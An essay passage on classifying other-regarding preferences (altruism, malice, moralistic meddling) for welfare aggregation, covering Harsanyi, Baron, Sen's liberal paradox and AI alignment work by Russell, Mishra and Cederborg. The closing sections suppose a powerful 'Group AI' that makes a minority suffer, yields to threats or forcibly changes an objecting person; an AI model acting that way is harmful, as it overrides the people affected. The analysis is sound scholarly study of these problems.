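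Ng's rule of counting happiness and ignoring pure concern doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose Ana's +4 is all happiness, and Ben, Carl, Dora and Ed would feel no different whatever she read. Then only the +4 counts, and she may read the novel. But if their feelings are as strong as their preferences, so that Dora suffers 3 units of distress and Ed gets 1 unit of pleasure from Ana's disappointment, the total is −2 again. Ng allowed that officials might have to disregard many such feelings for practical reasons and because of bad side effects. Without that exception, the more upset Dora became, the more influence she would have over what Ana reads, and the distress of the prejudiced majority in Williams's example would count again.

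Feelings and convictions therefore need different tests. Officials have to decide whether to count a real pleasure or pain that depends on how someone else lives, and whether it matters that people feel more for some than for others. A conviction may involve no pleasure or pain to count, and officials have to decide whether believing that others should live differently gives anyone a say in how those others live.

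### Envy, pride and machines

Engineers face the same choices if they build machines to satisfy human preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it should start out uncertain about those preferences, and it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. Taken literally, the first principle covers Ed's preference as well as Ana's.

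In lecture slides from the same year, Russell (2019) used another of Harsanyi's ideas. If people agree about how likely various future events are, then any policy that cannot be improved for one person without making someone else worse off maximises a weighted sum of their preferences. The slides also include a result that Russell published with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai in 2018 for people who disagree about the future, in which the weights depend on whose predictions turn out to be correct. If Ed's predictions were accurate, this would give his malice more weight. Both kinds of weights apply to everything a person wants, so they cannot remove Ed's malice and keep the rest of his preferences, as Harsanyi's filter does.

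The AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout summarised *Human Compatible* as a proposal to add up everyone's preferences, perhaps with less weight for motives such as envy. The worry was positional goods, which people value because others have less of them. For example, a machine that could build everyone a bigger house still couldn't give everyone the biggest house in the street.

Simple algebra shows why envy and pride are harder to filter than malice. Let b be Ben's ordinary welfare and c be Carl's. If Ben were malicious, his utility might be b − 0.5c. Suppose instead that he has no malice but cares about how he compares with Carl, so his utility rises by half the gap between them when he is ahead and falls by half the gap when he is behind. His utility is then b + 0.5(b − c), or 1.5b − 0.5c. Carl's good fortune lowers Ben's utility by as much as it would if Ben were malicious. If Carl cares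 only about himself, the two utilities add up to 1.5b + 0.5c, which gives Ben's welfare three times the weight of Carl's.

If Carl is as competitive as Ben, his utility is 1.5c − 0.5b. The competitive terms then cancel, and the total is b + c, which gives each man's welfare the same weight. So counting such preferences distorts the sum only when some people are more competitive than others. Harsanyi's list includes envy but not pride, so a machine that followed it literally would ignore Ben's wish to catch up with Carl but count his wish to stay ahead, although the same formula describes both.

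Designers could avoid the distortion by telling the machine to ignore comparisons, but then they would be deciding part of its objective themselves. Russell (2022) argued in *If We Succeed* that people have very little chance of specifying a machine's objectives completely and correctly. A list of motives to ignore is much shorter than a full set of objectives, but it can contain the same kind of mistake. If designers forget pride, or count Dora's conviction as harmless because she is not hostile, the machine will act on the mistake.

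An AI system could also become spiteful itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests filtering out human feedback that could encourage spite during training. It acknowledges that an AI without spite might be easier for others to exploit, but says this does not make reducing spite a bad idea on balance. This filter has a different purpose from Harsanyi's. An AI system with no spite of its own could still help Ed make Ana unhappy if its designers had told it to count whatever people want.

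## Can they be sorted by whether they follow what the other person wants?

A filter for ill will doesn't exclude Dora's preference, even though Ana's wishes have no effect on it. Ben wants Ana to read the novel because she wants to, and he would change his mind if she changed hers. So officials could ask whether people's preferences about Ana follow her own, rather than how people feel about her.

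### The economists' definition

Economists who study altruism define this difference by what a person's utility depends on. Let i be the person whose preference we want to classify, and j the person whom the preference is about. Then x_i is what i has or does, and x_j is what j has or does. The number u_j is j's own utility, which is higher the better her situation satisfies her own preferences, and U_i is i's utility once we include any concern for j. A non-paternalistic altruist has

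U_i = W(x_i, u_j), where U_i rises whenever u_j rises,

and a meddler has

U_i = V(x_i, x_j).

W and V are rules that each combine the two quantities in brackets into one number. In our example, x_j is whether Ana reads the novel and u_j is how well that suits her. Ben cares whether she reads it only because it affects u_j, while Dora cares about x_j directly. Ed's utility also depends on u_j, but it falls when u_j rises, so he is not an altruist.

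In *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, the economist Theodore Bergstrom (2004) extends the definition to a whole community. He calls someone purely altruistic if her utility depends only on people's private utilities, rises with her own private utility, and never falls when someone else's rises. Private utility is the benefit a person gets from her own consumption and from public goods, such as parks.

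Economists' use of "paternalistic" can be confusing. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, uses it for any preference about other people's outcomes, a usage he attributes to Jones-Lee (1992), in *Paternalistic Altruism and the Value of Statistical Life*. By that definition, Dora and Carl are both paternalistic, although only Carl is trying to help Ana.

The two equations also look more different than they are. In *Family Bargaining with Altruism*, Pollak (2022) describes a husband's preferences in two ways, by his wife's consumption and by her utility, and notes that economists can generally convert the second description into the first. Suppose Ana's utility is 4 if she reads the novel and 0 if she doesn't, and Ben gains a quarter of whatever she gains, so he gains 1 if she reads it. Fay, a neighbour who thinks everyone should read this novel, might also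 gain 1 if Ana reads it. As long as Ana wants to read it, nobody can tell Fay from Ben by looking at what each prefers or how strongly.

Agreement with someone can even come from malice. Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, calls people non-paternalistic if they accept any change that everyone else accepts and that does not harm their own interests. But Green warns that people can meet this condition without respecting anybody's wishes, and cites Sen's example of a prude who would rather read *Lady Chatterley's Lover* himself than let another man read it. The other man would enjoy the book, but would enjoy forcing it on the prude even more. Both would choose the prude as the reader, but only the prude is trying to protect someone.

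### Baron's four kinds of goal

In *Value Analysis of Political Behavior* (2003), the psychologist Jonathan Baron classifies people's goals by whether they depend on other people's goals and by whose behaviour they concern.

| | About one's own behaviour | About other people's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on other people's goals | Altruistic | Moral |
| Does not depend on other people's goals | Self-interested | Moralistic |

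Baron describes an altruistic goal as one person's replica of another person's goal, so it strengthens or weakens as the original does. A moral goal is a wish that other people act to achieve one another's goals as well as one's own. A moralistic goal is a goal for other people's behaviour that does not depend on what those people want. His examples include hostility to drug use, enforcing one religion against others and promoting one taste in dress or art.

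Ben's wish to lend Ana his copy is altruistic, and his wish that the neighbours leave her alone is moral. Dora's goal is moralistic. Ed has what Baron calls negative altruism, a wish for someone's goals to fail that is stronger the more strongly the person holds them. Baron mentions it in a note but does not discuss it. Carl is hard to classify. Baron concedes that altruism and moralism are hard to tell apart, because a true altruist may act against what someone says she wants if she says it only because of a false belief.

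Baron uses "behaviour" to mean voluntary behaviour. In his scheme, someone who wants people with homosexual desires to resist them has a moralistic goal, but someone who only wants constant supervision to stop them from acting on those desires does not. So Dora may not count as moralistic if she would be content with a locked library and does not care whether Ana agrees with her. Her preference is meddling either way, since she ignores Ana's wishes.

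As a utilitarian, Baron thought that moralistic and even sadistic goals count because somebody has them, and that officials should weigh them against the goals they obstruct, so he did not offer his classification as an input filter. He allowed exceptions for goals that people may be discouraged from forming if officials ignore them, and arguably for goals that depend on false beliefs. He also distinguished goals from opinions. A citizen may think that regulators should reject a vaccine without caring whether they do, and Baron would leave such an opinion out of a cost-benefit analysis. If part of Dora's −3 is only an opinion, officials could drop that part without ignoring anything she cares about.

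### Two probes

We can turn these definitions into a test by changing one fact at a time and seeing whose preference changes. The test is ours, not Baron's or the economists'.

The wants probe changes what Ana wants. Suppose she would now rather not read the novel, and feels this as strongly as she once wanted to read it, so that her +4 becomes −4. Ben's +1 becomes −1. Ed's −1 becomes +1, because he would now enjoy seeing her have to read it. Carl and Dora do not change. (If Ana merely lost interest, Ben's and Ed's numbers would both go to 0.)

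The facts probe keeps Ana's wishes fixed and changes what people know about the book. If everyone learns that the book is harmless, Carl's −3 becomes 0 and Dora's −3 stays, just as when Harsanyi's method corrected people's mistakes.

| Person | At first | If Ana would rather not read it | If the book is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +4 | −4 | +4 |
| Ben | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Carl | −3 | −3 | 0 |
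| Dora | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Ed | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Together, the two probes can separate Ben, Carl, Dora and Ed, because each responds differently. If officials keep Ana's preference and Ben's, the total is 4 + 1 = +5. If they also keep Carl's, because he too is trying to benefit her, the total is 4 + 1 − 3 = +2. In both cases Ana reads the novel, which she does not under Harsanyi's filter, and Ben's goodwill counts, which it does not under Chang's. But keeping preferences like Carl's can change the outcome in other cases. If a second neighbour shared his fears just as strongly, counting both men's preferences would give 4 + 1 − 3 − 3 = −1, and the community would ban the book.

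The facts probe is especially useful with people who describe a moral objection as a practical one. Baron notes that people with moralistic goals usually also believe that those goals have good consequences. For example, many people who find human cloning repulsive also list its dangers, but he thinks those dangers could all disappear without weakening their opposition. Such people sound like Carl at first, but they would still object if the dangers were gone, as Dora does.

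People may also follow someone's wishes only partly. The economist Max Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, models a person who can choose one of two options for somebody else, and who judges each option by

φ × its value by her own taste + (1 − φ) × its value to the other person, as she sees it.

Each value is 1 for the preferred option and 0 for the other, and φ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that she gives her own taste. Suppose a neighbour dislikes the novel and has a φ of 0.6. When Ana wants to read it, the neighbour gives reading a value of 0.4 and not reading 0.6, so she opposes it by 0.2. When Ana doesn't want to read it, the values are 0 and 1, so she opposes it by 1. She opposes it both times, but unlike Dora, she is affected by Ana's wishes. With a φ of 0.4, she would favour reading by 0.2 when Ana wants to read it and oppose it by 1 when Ana doesn't, so she would look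 more like Ben.

Officials therefore need to measure how far a preference moves, as well as whether it changes sides. In this model, half the distance it moves equals 1 − φ, the weight that the neighbour gives to Ana's wishes. When φ is 0.6, the preference moves 0.8, so the weight is 0.4. When φ is 0.4, it moves 1.2, so the weight is 0.6. Officials could in principle count only that part of the neighbour's preference. But they would have to know what the neighbour would prefer in both situations, and an aggregator that receives one number from each person has only one of those preferences.

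The wants probe does not detect favouritism unless officials apply it to everyone affected. The townspeople who backed the majority applicant for the scholarship would stop backing him if he no longer wanted it, so they seem to pass. Officials would notice the favouritism only if they also varied the minority applicant's wishes and found that the townspeople respond less to them. Baron would call some of these preferences moralistic by definition, because a goal for other people's behaviour that comes from caring only about some people does not depend on what the rest want. That definition would also cover a father's preference that the teacher spend more time on his daughter than on her classmates.

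### Wants that are hard to follow

A two-year-old who struggles during a vaccination wants the nurse to stop. His mother still wants him vaccinated, so on the wants probe she looks like Carl and Dora. On the facts probe she looks like Carl, because she would take the boy home if she learned that the vaccine was useless. Most people would think it absurd to discard her preference as meddling.

Baron's definition of goals as standards that people endorse on reflection helps explain why. He says that very young children might have no goals, in which case the boy's mother is not overriding one of his. She may be following what he would want if he could understand the situation, and Baron thinks it is sensible to ask what a child would want in that case. So for small children, it seems right to keep preferences like Carl's while still excluding Dora's.

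Parents might instead try to follow what a child will want when he grows up, but they help determine what that will be. The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* describes a similar problem in adults. Paul has an artist's preferences. On a scale from 0 to 1, he rates life as a successful banker who has come to love banking at 0.3. If he became that banker, he would rate the same life at 1. A mother who pushes her son towards banking can truthfully say that he will thank her, but she could perhaps have said the same about art. Baron accepts that parents may sometimes be right to cultivate a taste for education or classical music. But a child's later gratitude cannot show that his parents were following his wishes, because their influence may have produced it.

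Addiction poses a problem because an addicted person has conflicting wants. Harsanyi describes Jack, a heavy smoker who decides he should give up but can seldom resist a cigarette. Jack's desire to smoke may feel stronger than his desire to stop, and it certainly has more effect on what he does. Harsanyi still thinks Jack prefers to stop if, for example, he has gone to a doctor for help. A friend who hides Jack's cigarettes is then following his preference, even though he may shout at her.

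We can check this with the wants probe by imagining that Jack decided, after careful reflection, that the pleasure was worth the risk. If his friend still wouldn't give the cigarettes back, she is imposing her own view. The same test applies to doctors who care for dying patients. Harsanyi presumes that most patients would want to keep taking painkillers even if they were addicted, but he mentions that Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly. A doctor who follows patients' wishes would prescribe the drugs to patients who want them but not to Freud.

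When oppression has shaped someone's wishes, following them may not be kind. Suppose that Ana grew up among people who punished girls for reading novels, and now says she doesn't want to read one. Ben, who follows her wishes, would drop his support for her reading it. A friend who still wanted her to read the book would fail the wants probe, although he may understand her better than Ben does. Voorhoeve says that coercion, oppression or an unduly limiting environment might discredit a person's view of her own welfare, but he sets such cases aside. They are also difficult to identify in practice, because everyone's tastes depend partly on upbringing. Dora could say that a permissive upbringing made Ana want to read the novel. One safeguard would be to make sure that nobody will punish Ana whatever she reads, and then ask her again before overruling her wish.

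If a patient is unconscious and cannot state a wish, officials can still ask how her relatives would respond to evidence of what she wanted. Suppose they insist on an operation, and someone then finds a letter in which she refused it. Relatives who change their minds were trying to follow her wishes. Those who don't may have a reason to doubt the letter, or they may want the operation regardless of her wishes. Baron thinks that people's goals can matter even after they die, so the patient's silence does not mean that she has no goals. When there is no evidence of what a person wanted, as with someone severely disabled from birth, officials can use only the facts probe.

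The last hard case concerns a person whose own wish is malicious. Suppose Gus is devoted to Ed and wants him to have whatever he wants. If Ed stopped wanting Ana to be unhappy, Gus would stop supporting it, so he passes the wants probe as easily as Ben does. But if officials count Gus's preference, they let Ed's malice back in. To see this in symbols, let a, e and g be the private utilities of Ana, Ed and Gus. Suppose Ed's full utility is e − 0.5a, and Gus gains half of whatever Ed gains. Then Gus's utility is

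g + 0.5(e − 0.5a) = g + 0.5e − 0.25a.

Gus has nothing against Ana, but his utility still falls when hers rises.

Bergstrom's definition deals with this because it requires that nobody's utility fall when another person's private utility rises, so Gus is not purely altruistic. Officials could still count his support for Ed's dinner and holidays and leave out his support for Ed's malice. Baron would not make this exception. He thinks an altruist wants other people to achieve their goals, whatever they are, and must also care about the people those goals would hurt.

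But the restriction to private utility works only if officials are strict about what counts as a public good. If they count the town's moral tone as one, as they might count clean air, Dora's objection to the novel becomes part of her private utility. Her friends could then support her objection out of pure altruism.

### "She would agree if she understood"

In all the hard cases, officials are tempted to follow what people would want under better conditions instead of what they want now. Harsanyi's "true" preferences, which he later called informed preferences, are a general version of this idea. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than medicine A. Ron wants to get well, so Harsanyi concludes that his informed preference is for A. A friend who hopes the doctor will give Ron A is surely following Ron's wishes in some sense.

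Carl can say the same about Ana, that if she knew what the book would do to her, she wouldn't want to read it. In the economists' notation, he replaces u_j, her actual utility, with his estimate of what her utility would be if she were informed. But without some limit on these estimates, the definition no longer excludes anyone, because any meddler can make V(x_i, x_j) look like W(x_i, u_j) by choosing a suitable estimate of u_j. Dora could say that if Ana really understood right and wrong, she would share Dora's view, and could then claim to be following Ana's informed preference.

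Harsanyi tried to prevent this by insisting that we judge a person only by his own informed preferences, not by ours. He thought it morally unacceptable to ask a competent adult to live by somebody else's values, and he saw no rational grounds for defining a person's real interests by them. In his example, Peter could become either a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer may say that Peter has overestimated his ability, will lose interest, or won't find a job, because those are claims about what will satisfy Peter. But the observer may not say that Peter chose wrongly because mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, if Peter has no wish to choose a career on that basis.

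This rule separates Carl from Dora fairly well. It allows Carl to object that the novel will give Ana nightmares, which she hates. It doesn't allow Dora to object that reading it is simply wrong, unless Ana already has some commitment that the book would violate. The rule works less well if Dora believes that reading the novel will send Ana to hell. Her claim then seems to be about consequences, like Carl's, and no one can run the facts probe on it because no one can show her that the danger isn't there.

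In a note, Harsanyi recognised a more general difficulty. Nobody has direct access to the correct facts, so anyone working out another person's informed preferences has to rely on the best information he has. Two observers with different beliefs will therefore attribute different informed preferences to the same person. When that person works out her own informed preferences, she uses the beliefs she already has, so the result matches her actual preferences. Whenever Carl and Ana disagree about the facts, then, Carl will sincerely conclude that Ana is mistaken, even when the mistake is his.

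Other parts of Harsanyi's account could also help a meddler. He suggests that if most knowledgeable people value something and one person shows no interest in it, she would probably value it too if she knew more, unless something prevents her from enjoying it. This is often reasonable, but it would let a well-read majority conclude that Ana must share its taste in novels. He also disregards spurious preferences, such as those people adopt to be fashionable, so Carl could say that Ana wants to read the book only because everyone is talking about it. The philosopher Richard Arneson, whose standard Voorhoeve discusses, goes further and asks what a person would want for herself after ideally long and calm deliberation, with no errors of reasoning. The more a standard idealizes Ana, the less her actual statements can count as evidence against someone else's claims about what she would want.

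An observer can also accept a person's aims but substitute his own attitude to risk. In Mori's example, a car passenger and a government both want the passenger to avoid serious injury, but the government may be more cautious and make him wear a seat belt. Ana may dislike nightmares but think a good novel is worth a one-in-ten chance of them. If Carl would ban the book at that level of risk, he shares her dislike of nightmares but isn't following her preference, because her preference includes how much risk she will accept.

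Often the best check is to give the person the information. If Carl believes that Ana would agree with him once she understood, he should be willing to tell her what he knows and accept her decision. If he would rather not let her decide, he probably cares more about the result than about her informed wishes. He might even prefer her to know less. In Grossmann's model, a person who puts some weight on his own taste can gain from another's ignorance when her mistakes lead her to the option he favours. Grossmann calls withholding information for this reason "paternalism by omission".

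Telling Ana also makes it less necessary to count Carl's preference. Suppose she hears his warning and her +4 drops to −1. Ben's preference drops with it, to −0.25, so the total is −1.25 and she doesn't read the book. If she hears the warning and stays at +4, the total is +5 and she reads it. In both cases Ana's preference already takes Carl's warning into account, so adding his −3 would count his worry twice. What he knows about how the book might affect her is more useful as information for her than as a reason to count his preference. The mother of the two-year-old cannot explain the vaccine to her son, so officials would have to rely on her judgement of what is good for him, and on the facts probe to check that this is what she is judging.

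## Can protected domains replace the sorting of preferences?

To sort preferences, officials have to know a lot about people, such as what Carl and Dora would want if the book were harmless. They could avoid these inquiries by asking whose decision it is. Suppose Ana's reading falls in her protected domain, the set of choices about her own life that only her preferences may settle. Officials then count only her +4 and don't need to know why the other four want what they want.

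Sen (1970) says in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that if someone prefers pink walls to white ones, and nothing else in society changes, she should have pink walls even if most people would like to see them white.

For Ana, this gives the same result as counting only personal preferences. The two approaches differ when nobody's private life is at stake. Dworkin's filter excludes kind preferences from every decision, including the one about the stray dogs, while a protected domain excludes them only from decisions that belong to one person. Whether to build the winter shelter isn't one person's decision, so the community can count everyone's concern for the dogs and build it. Protected domains therefore seem to stop Dora from interfering while still letting people be generous. But Sen found that they can conflict with another principle that most people accept.

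### Prude, Lewd and one copy of a book

The conflict appears in Sen's story of the prude and *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Two men, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of the book and rank the possible outcomes like this.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Lewd puts Prude's reading first because he would enjoy seeing him squirm.

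Suppose society ranks the three outcomes by two rules. If two outcomes differ only in whether one man reads the book, that man's preference decides how society ranks them. If both men prefer one outcome to another, society ranks it higher, as the weak Pareto principle requires.

1. "Nobody reads it" and "Prude reads it" differ only in what Prude does. He prefers not to read, so nobody reading ranks above Prude reading.
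2. "Lewd reads it" and "nobody reads it" differ only in what Lewd does. He prefers to read, so Lewd reading ranks above nobody reading.
3. "Prude reads it" and "Lewd reads it" differ in what both men do, so neither man's domain settles the matter. But both prefer that Prude read it, so Prude reading ranks above Lewd reading.

Together, these steps give

Prude reads > Lewd reads > nobody reads > Prude reads.

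The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome society picks, its rules rank another one higher. Sen proved more generally that no procedure can accept every possible set of rankings, obey the weak Pareto principle and give at least two people each a protected choice between at least one pair of outcomes.

Neither Lewd nor Prude has to be malicious. Suppose Lewd believes the novel would free Prude from his shame and make him happier, and cares more about this than about reading it himself, while Prude wants to protect Lewd's character. Their rankings are the same as before, so the circle remains. Harsanyi's filter would remove Lewd's wish to see Prude squirm, but not his wish to help Prude.

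Kindness like Ben's, however, cannot produce this circle, which arises only because both men meddle. Lewd has to prefer Prude reading the book to nobody reading it, even though Lewd reads nothing in either case and Prude would rather not read. If Lewd wanted Prude to have what Prude wants, he would rank those two outcomes the other way round. Similarly, Prude has to prefer nobody reading the book to Lewd reading it, even though Prude reads nothing in either case and Lewd wants to read.

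### Assuming that people don't meddle too much

In 1975 Julian Blau proposed a condition under which the conflict disappears. He called a person meddlesome if he opposes someone else's preference about that person's own choice more strongly than he holds his own preference about his own choice. The rankings alone show that both Prude and Lewd are meddlesome. Prude's objection to Lewd's reading spans his whole ranking, from best to worst, while his own wish not to read covers only the step from best to middle. Lewd's wish that Prude read also spans his whole ranking, while his own wish to read covers only one step. If either man were not meddlesome, there would be no circle.

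Ben's altruism passes Blau's test because he doesn't oppose anything Ana wants for herself. Loving paternalism may fail it. For example, a father who cares more about whether his grown-up son smokes than about whether he smokes himself is meddlesome, however good his reasons.

*The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* lists limiting the preferences that a procedure must handle as one of the standard ways to escape Sen's paradox. But Blau's condition mainly identifies when rights and unanimity are compatible. A preference aggregator has to handle whatever preferences people have, and two of those people may have preferences like Prude's and Lewd's.

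### Trading a right away

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed instead that people should be able to waive their rights, and Chang defends the idea. Prude has a right not to read the book, but if he uses it, Lewd will use his own right to read the book, which is the outcome Prude likes least. If they agree to waive their rights, Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't, which both prefer to Lewd reading it.

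Sen objected that Gibbard's system sacrifices rights whenever they conflict with unanimity, so that people's wishes about each other's lives override their wishes about their own. Chang replies that the same man holds both wishes and cares more about what the other man reads, so nobody else is overruling him. Stopping the exchange for his own good would be a kind of paternalism.

Sen also pointed out that Lewd cannot make sure Prude reads the book after receiving it. Chang says that Karni (1976) showed, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, how cheaters can manipulate Gibbard's solution. These are serious practical problems, but they don't show that the exchange would be a bad outcome if the two men could carry it out.

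Sen's last objection was that one of the men might refuse to trade because he believes that people should read what they like. Sen thought that both might still be happier if they traded, so respecting the refusal would then violate a Pareto principle based on happiness. Chang finds this version of the principle much less compelling. If Lewd refuses after considering everything he cares about, the two men do not both want the trade. Sen wrote in 1992 that he saw no general reason why people should not exchange rights of this kind.

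Waivable rights would let Dora influence Ana, but only by offering something that Ana accepts in return. Suppose Dora, who objects to the novel on moral grounds, offers Ana a theatre ticket if she leaves it unread. The ticket is worth 5 to Ana and reading the novel is worth 4, so she accepts and is better off by 1. People can also act on goodwill in this way, through gifts and favours that others are free to refuse. The arrangement is less attractive if Ana depends on Dora for her job or her home, since she may then agree out of fear.

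An outsider may also object to such bargains on principle. Chang sees no reason to ignore this objection if officials count what Prude and Lewd want for each other. Support for the bargain is then no longer unanimous, so the Pareto principle does not support it. But the outsider cannot stop the bargain, because the rights belong to Prude and Lewd.

### Asking not to be counted

In 1976 Sen proposed keeping the rights and limiting the unanimity rule. People could say which of their preferences they wanted to count. Lewd might admit that he would love to see Prude read the book, but say that it is none of his business and that officials should ignore the wish. Step 3 then fails, because only one of the two preferences for Prude's reading over Lewd's still counts. The remaining steps rank Lewd reading the book first, nobody reading it second and Prude reading it third. One person who limits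 their preferences in this way is enough to prevent each potential conflict.

This treats altruism well, because only the person who holds an altruistic preference can exclude it. Ben could ask officials to count his support for Ana, and people who love dogs could ask them to count their concern for the dogs. But it relies on people choosing to withdraw their meddling preferences, and neither Lewd nor Prude, as Sen first describes them, gives any sign of wanting to do so. Goodin's bargain, in which people give up meddling if everyone else does, at least offered them something in return.

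The philosopher Robert Nozick gave rights complete priority. On his view, people first use their rights, which settles some features of the world, and society ranks only the possibilities that remain. In Sen's story, Prude leaves the book alone, Lewd reads it and nothing remains to rank. The economist Suzumura traces a line of later research to this idea. That research used game theory to describe rights, in effect treating a right as a set of moves a person may make. Ana's right would then be to open the book or leave it shut, whatever anyone thinks of the result.

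Chang extends Gibbard's solution from personal liberties to fairness in general, so his theory saves the dogs' shelter only if nobody objects. Kaplow and Shavell thought it odd that a trivial difference could have a large effect. In their example, one reform leaves one person a penny better off, and another leaves him a penny worse off. Everyone else gains equally from both. Under Chang's rule, everyone's external preferences count in favour of the first reform but not the second.

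Chang accepts the jump because he thinks the two cases differ in kind. Only the second reform imposes a loss on someone, however small, so that others can have what they want for other people. That is a good reason to let him complain, but it is less clear why a complaint about a penny should make officials ignore everyone else's goodwill entirely. In a large population someone will nearly always lose a penny, so Chang's theory will seldom count altruism at all.

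### Rights for what ballots cannot show

Dworkin had a different reason for protecting certain choices. Officials who want to ignore external preferences cannot pick them out of an election result, because a ballot doesn't show the voter's reasons. A neighbour may vote against a bookshop because he wants a quiet street or because he thinks the books are sinful.

Dworkin's solution was to identify in advance which decisions are likely to depend on external preferences and take them away from the majority. His examples were free expression and free choice in personal and sexual relations. These rights guard against a defect in voting, while Kaplow and Shavell see rights mainly as rules for officials who cannot be trusted to maximise welfare. Chang notes that rights of the latter kind would not protect anyone from an honest official whose idea of welfare includes satisfying the majority's prejudices.

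Dworkin's rights also cover different choices than Sen's domains do. Sen protects choices between outcomes that differ only in one person's life. A public speech affects everyone who hears it, so it falls outside such a domain, but Dworkin would protect it because people often want to silence views they dislike.

Dworkin's institutions leave more room for altruism than his theory does. Voters may support whatever they like outside the protected areas, so the community could approve the dogs' shelter by four votes to one even if Ed objected. Unfortunately, votes based on favouritism would also count fully there. The ten townspeople who wanted the majority applicant to have the scholarship could vote for him unless some right against discrimination stopped them. Someone still has to judge where bad motives are likely to matter, but only once for each kind of decision, without questioning every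 voter.

### One answer for everyone

The phrase "protected domain" also appears in AI research. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied Sen's theorem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses reward models and was then used for GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama. Mishra treated the people who judge the outputs as voters. Each voter's protected domain is a set of pairs of outputs, and only that voter's preference should decide between the outputs in each pair. Mishra concluded that no democratic version of the method can respect the private ethical preferences of more than one voter, and recommended building separate models for particular groups or tasks instead of one model for everyone.

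The example meant to illustrate this does not produce a circle. A model can state that a political party is fascist, that it is not fascist, or that the matter is complicated. Voter A ranks "complicated" first, "fascist" second and "not fascist" last. Voter B ranks "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" last. If A decides between "complicated" and "fascist", and B decides between "not fascist" and "complicated", the result is

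not fascist > complicated > fascist.

This is an ordinary ranking, because a circle would require both voters to prefer "fascist" to "not fascist", and B prefers the opposite. Sen's theorem is still correct, and a different pair of rankings would illustrate it. For instance, B could rank "fascist" first, "not fascist" second and "complicated" last, though that would be strange for someone who rejects the accusation.

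A more basic problem is that none of these answers affects only A or only B. Whether Prude reads a book can be a fact about Prude's life alone, but if a model gives everyone the same answer about the party, changing that answer changes what every user reads. With a thousand users, letting A choose would give her power over the other 999. A single output for everyone therefore leaves nobody a protected domain in the sense that motivated Sen, so his theorem has no private choices to apply to. The conflict between rights and unanimity disappears, but only because the group makes every decision, and Dora and Ed have a say in the group like anyone else.

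Protected domains become possible again if a system can give different people different answers. Two versions of it might behave identically except in their conversations with Ana, and her preference could then settle which version to use. This would also work for another of Mishra's examples, a student who doesn't want to encounter language that she considers racist. The system could avoid such language with her without changing how it talks to her classmates.

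Giving each group its own model doesn't fully solve the problem, since Sen's conflict can arise between just two people. If Prude and Lewd belong to the same group, and each cares more about the answers the other gets from the model than about his own, sharing a model recreates the problem. Individual settings would give each man control of his own conversations, though both might still want to trade.

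### A say in what an AI wants for you

A chatbot that gives Ana an unwelcome answer does limited harm. But in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers a hypothetical AI that is powerful enough to reorganise the world and takes its goals from billions of people. Cederborg uses the term "Group AI" for any system that does what a group wants, and asks who would gain influence over such a system under various ways of combining people's wishes.

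Suppose the AI always chooses an option that would beat every other option in a two-way vote. If 51 per cent of people agree about everything and would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49 per cent suffer, the AI must make the minority suffer as much as possible. In ordinary politics, a majority that cared so little about this would not risk a civil war over it. An AI that can impose the majority's will without loss or danger to the majority removes that restraint.

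Adding up preferences can give one unusual person control. Some methods first rescale each person's numbers to have the same variance, a measure of spread. Cederborg imagines Bob, who cares about exactly one outcome and finds all others equally worthless. If there are n outcomes, rescaling makes the gap between Bob's favourite and everything else about √n. Someone who likes half the outcomes and dislikes the other half equally gets a gap of only 2. If N such people all dislike Bob's favourite, it still gets the highest total when √n is greater than 2N. For 8 billion people, this takes about 2.6 × 10²⁰ possible outcomes, and an AI that could rearrange the world would have far more to choose from.

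A third method lets representatives bargain on the assumption that, if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person's vote will decide. This protects minorities, but it also rewards threats. Suppose a group of 1,000 people includes Bill, who thinks that everyone else deserves to suffer. If Bill would use his one-in-a-thousand chance to reduce everyone else's welfare by 100,000 units each, each of them faces an expected loss of 100 and should accept any deal with him that would leave them with a smaller loss. If he wanted to reduce their welfare by only 100 units each, the expected loss would be 0.1 and he could demand very little. The more harm Bill wants to do, the more he can demand in return for not voting for it. Ben gains no such advantage from wishing people well, since nobody needs to make concessions to stop him from doing harm.

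Cederborg argues that if designers forbade the representatives to propose anything that makes anyone worse off, the AI would have no permitted options. Among billions of people, Cederborg says, every possible action makes things worse for somebody, and so does doing nothing.

Cederborg concludes that each person must have meaningful influence over which preferences about her the AI adopts. Cederborg argues this with the case of Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who enjoys it. Everyone else wants him to change, everyone feels equally strongly, and the AI could alter him without side effects. Nobody has any view about autonomy or obeying the group. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, but giving him a real say over its plans for him would mean leaving him alone. No system can do both, so Cederborg would give up the aim of doing what the group wants.

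One commenter replied that developers are unlikely to build a Group AI, because they would rather have a system that follows their own instructions. Cederborg answered that an obedient system might come first, and people might then use it to build a Group AI. Nobody knows how likely that is, but the calculations about Bob and Bill also apply to less powerful systems that combine preferences in the same ways.

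Cederborg's requirement could exclude less altruism than a protected domain does. Within Ana's domain, officials ignore Ben's preference. If Ana instead has a say over which wishes about her the AI adopts, she can accept Ben's and refuse Dora's and Ed's. She might accept Carl's if she trusts his judgement. Goodwill would then count when the person it concerns welcomes it, and nobody would have to investigate the motives behind it. But Cederborg does not specify how much influence is meaningful, and describes the requirement as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

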